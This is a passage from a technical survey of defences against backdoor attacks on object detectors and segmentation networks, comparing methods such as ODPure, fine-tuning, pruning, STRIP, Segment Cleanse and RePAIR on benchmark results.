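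The paper also adapted ZIP, a method for cleaning a classifier's input. Against a misclassification attack on COCO, ZIP lowered the success rate from 94.6% to 2.8%, close to ODPure's 1.5%. But mAP was only 30.6, compared with 52.0 for ODPure. A classifier's defence can afford to blur away detail as long as the main subject remains recognisable, whereas a detector needs that detail to find small objects and place their boxes. (ZIP was still far better than nothing, since the attack alone had reduced mAP to 0.4.)

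ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames a second would record 450 frames in that time. The ODPure paper suggests using the method for safety audits and for cleaning datasets until faster diffusion models are available.

### Retraining a backdoored detector

Fine-tuning and pruning came from work on classifiers, but they make few assumptions about the model's output. In fine-tuning, the defender continues training on clean data to try to remove the network's response to the trigger. In pruning, the defender removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, since they may serve only the backdoor.

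Luo and colleagues' attack survived both, but they judged it by average precision and did not count how many objects stayed hidden.

Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned traffic-sign detectors that had the BadDet+ backdoor, and measured the effect by counting objects. They used 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of their training data, and repeated each test ten times with different images. They also tried a variant called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes. In most cases, the detectors still missed more than 40% of marked signs.

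The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on so little data is largely insufficient. That is fair for a safety-critical system, but fine-tuning did have some effect, since BadDet+ hid 84% to 98% of signs without it. For misclassification, the older BadDet attack generally survived better than BadDet+. The researchers did not test pruning, because existing versions are made for convolutional classifiers and would need substantial changes to work on transformers such as DINO.

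### Six defences adapted to segmentation

In a wider test, Zhang and colleagues adapted six defences to segmentation and ran them against BADSEG and three older attacks. Three of the defences try to remove the backdoor.

Fine-tuning trained each model for ten more passes on clean data. Pruning switched off the least active channels in the last layer. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for training images with unusual losses, on the theory that a network learns poisoned examples differently, and retrains without them. The table gives the share of the pixels it targeted that the attack still changed after each defence.

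| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, 10% clean data | Pruning, 10% of channels | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues' "hidden" attack | 18.2% | 14.2% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| Object-free | 78.6% | 31.2% | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| Influencer | 83.1% | 38.7% | 82.0% | 71.8% |
| BADSEG, car becomes person | 93.5% | 49.0% | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| BADSEG, car becomes road | 94.3% | 52.9% | 93.4% | 77.5% |
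| BADSEG, road becomes car | 98.4% | 58.1% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| BADSEG, sidewalk becomes road | 93.2% | 56.3% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| BADSEG, one marked car | 90.8% | 51.8% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| BADSEG, marked red cars | 92.0% | 53.9% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

Fine-tuning helped most, but only with enough clean data. With 1% of the data, the attack that turns cars into road still changed 90.5% of pixels. BADSEG stayed ahead of the older attacks after fine-tuning partly because its success rates were higher to begin with. Those rates fell by 40% to 48% of their initial values, compared with 53% for Influencer and 60% for the object-free attack.

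Pruning barely weakened the attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because segmentation networks spread the trigger's features over many channels and positions. They also pruned lightly, removing at most a tenth of the channels in one layer. ABL harmed the model more than it weakened most of the attacks. Mean IoU on ordinary images was between 52 and 59 afterwards, compared with 63.2 for an unpoisoned model.

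The other three defences try to recognise images that contain a trigger:

- STRIP blends each image with others and measures how uncertain the predictions become. A triggered image should stay unusually certain.
- TeCo damages the image in 15 ways and measures how much the segmentation changes.
- Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among the network's internal features.

STRIP's ROC-AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52, and it caught fewer than 11% of triggered images. TeCo scored between 0.48 and 0.61 at its most sensitive setting and caught no triggered images at its strictest. Beatrix scored at most 0.53 when it examined the class that covered most of the image.

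### Why a small error disappears in the average

These methods need one score per image. To adapt STRIP, Zhang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of every pixel and combined the values into one score for the whole image. If the score is a simple average and the trigger changes the uncertainty by $\Delta h$ on a fraction $q$ of the pixels, the score moves by only

$$\Delta S = q\,\Delta h$$

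In a hypothetical street scene, a car covers 1% of the image and the trigger lowers the uncertainty of the car's pixels by 0.5. The image's score, its average uncertainty, falls by 0.005. If the scores of ordinary scenes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, this is a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, and the best possible ROC-AUC is 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the trigger changed every pixel by the same amount, as it changes a classifier's entire output, the score would move by ten standard deviations and detection would be almost perfect.

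This cannot be the only reason, because STRIP scored 0.49 on the attack that turns sidewalk into road, which changes a much larger area than erasing one car. The trigger may also stop working when another picture is blended over it, in which case the certainty that STRIP tests for would never appear.

Examining one class at a time did not solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues applied Beatrix only to the features of cars, its ROC-AUC on the attack that relabels sidewalk as road rose to 0.66, and it caught 55% of triggered images. But it caught none of the images in which the attack relabelled cars as road or people. If Beatrix relied on the model's own labels to find the cars, this relabelling would have excluded the pixels Beatrix needed to examine.

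TeCo and ODPure use the same 15 kinds of image corruption but get very different results. TeCo summarises each corrupted image with one mIoU score, while ODPure tracks where each object appears. This fits the idea that defences for detection and segmentation models should compare objects or regions instead of whole images, but the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks differ and ODPure also restores the images.

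### Segment Cleanse and RePAIR

Two defences were designed for segmentation. One is Segment Cleanse, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with their object-free attack. It adapts Neural Cleanse by reconstructing possible triggers for individual objects, then retrains the model to ignore any it finds. The defender needs clean data and permission to change the model.

RePAIR (October 2026) corrects the model's output without changing its weights. Brosch and Maag found that a backdoor can change a pixel's final label much more than it changes the network's internal features. For example, a network may output "road" for a pixel whose internal features still look like those of a car.

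They describe the attack as moving probability $\xi$ from the victim class $v$ to the target class $t$:

$$q = p + \xi\,(e_t - e_v)$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities without the trigger, $q$ is the list with it, and $e_c$ is a list with a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. If a pixel starts at 70% car and 20% road, moving more than 25 percentage points makes road the more likely of the two. RePAIR tries to move the probability back, although it knows neither $\xi$ nor, at first, the two classes.

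On convolutional networks, RePAIR first averages the internal features of each class over a pool of unlabelled images, then compares every pixel's features with these averages. If many pixels have features close to the car average but the model classifies them as road, car and road are probably the victim and target classes. RePAIR scores every possible pair, which means 342 pairs for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of classes, but scoring a pair takes far less computation than searching for a trigger.

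The method next discards images that look poisoned and uses the others as a reference. When the model is in use, RePAIR marks pixels with a suspicious mismatch, shifts their features towards those of the victim class and reruns the rest of the network. If the label is still wrong, it adjusts the scores of the two classes directly. Transformers need a more elaborate version that combines features from several layers.

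Brosch and Maag compared the defences on Cityscapes. The table gives the share of victim pixels that still received the attacker's label, except in the last row, which gives the average mIoU on ordinary images. The first four columns of results are for DeepLabV3+ and the last three are for SegFormer, a transformer.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR | SegFormer: no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR |
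|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, near trigger | 88.6% | 56.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 26.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Influencer, random labels | 97.4% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 28.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| ConSeg | 86.2% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 75.5% | 0.5% |
| Object-free | 60.8% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| BADSEG, car becomes road | 95.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
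| BADSEG, car becomes person | 97.0% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 1.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| BADSEG, road becomes car | 96.9% | 86.4% | 96.9% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| BADSEG, sidewalk becomes road | 96.8% | 97.7% | 37.0% | 7.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Average mIoU, ordinary images | 73.3 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 72.3 |

On DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse was excellent against artificial triggers that turn cars into road, and slightly better than RePAIR on three attacks. It did not change the attack success rate at all for ConSeg, whose trigger is a motorcycle, probably because it found no trigger and left the model unchanged. On SegFormer, it did little against any attack.

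Fine-tuning appears effective in some results, but it halved the model's performance on ordinary images, leaving it too inaccurate to be useful. Pruning again had little effect, and ABL reduced average mIoU to 41.0 on DeepLabV3+ and 22.5 on SegFormer.

RePAIR's results are by far the most consistent, but its 0.0% attack success rates on SegFormer are somewhat suspicious. Even a model without a backdoor normally mislabels a few car pixels as road, especially along the edges, so the zeros suggest that RePAIR sometimes assigns the victim class too readily. The success rate would not capture this error, because it counts only pixels that truly belong to the victim class. The average mIoU on ordinary images would reflect it, and that fell by 3.5 points on SegFormer.

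The defence was weaker on PASCAL VOC, where between 5.4% and 19.7% of victim pixels still received the attacker's label. The dataset's "background" class covers everything except the main object, which makes the internal features less informative. On ADE20K, the attacks were too weak to test the defence usefully.

RePAIR also depends on the victim's features surviving inside the network. The attackers in these tests only poisoned data, but one who controlled training could try to change the internal features along with the label, much as BadDet+ adds its own penalty to the loss. The method also needs evidence of the attack in its image pool. Without triggered images, there may be no mismatch to find, and RePAIR stays inactive when the evidence is too weak.

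Finally, RePAIR picks one victim class and one target class, which suits an attack that always makes the model label cars as road. The object-free attack can have a different victim class each time, but Brosch and Maag tested it only on cars. If RePAIR has learned to restore cars, it may not restore a pedestrian carrying the same trigger.
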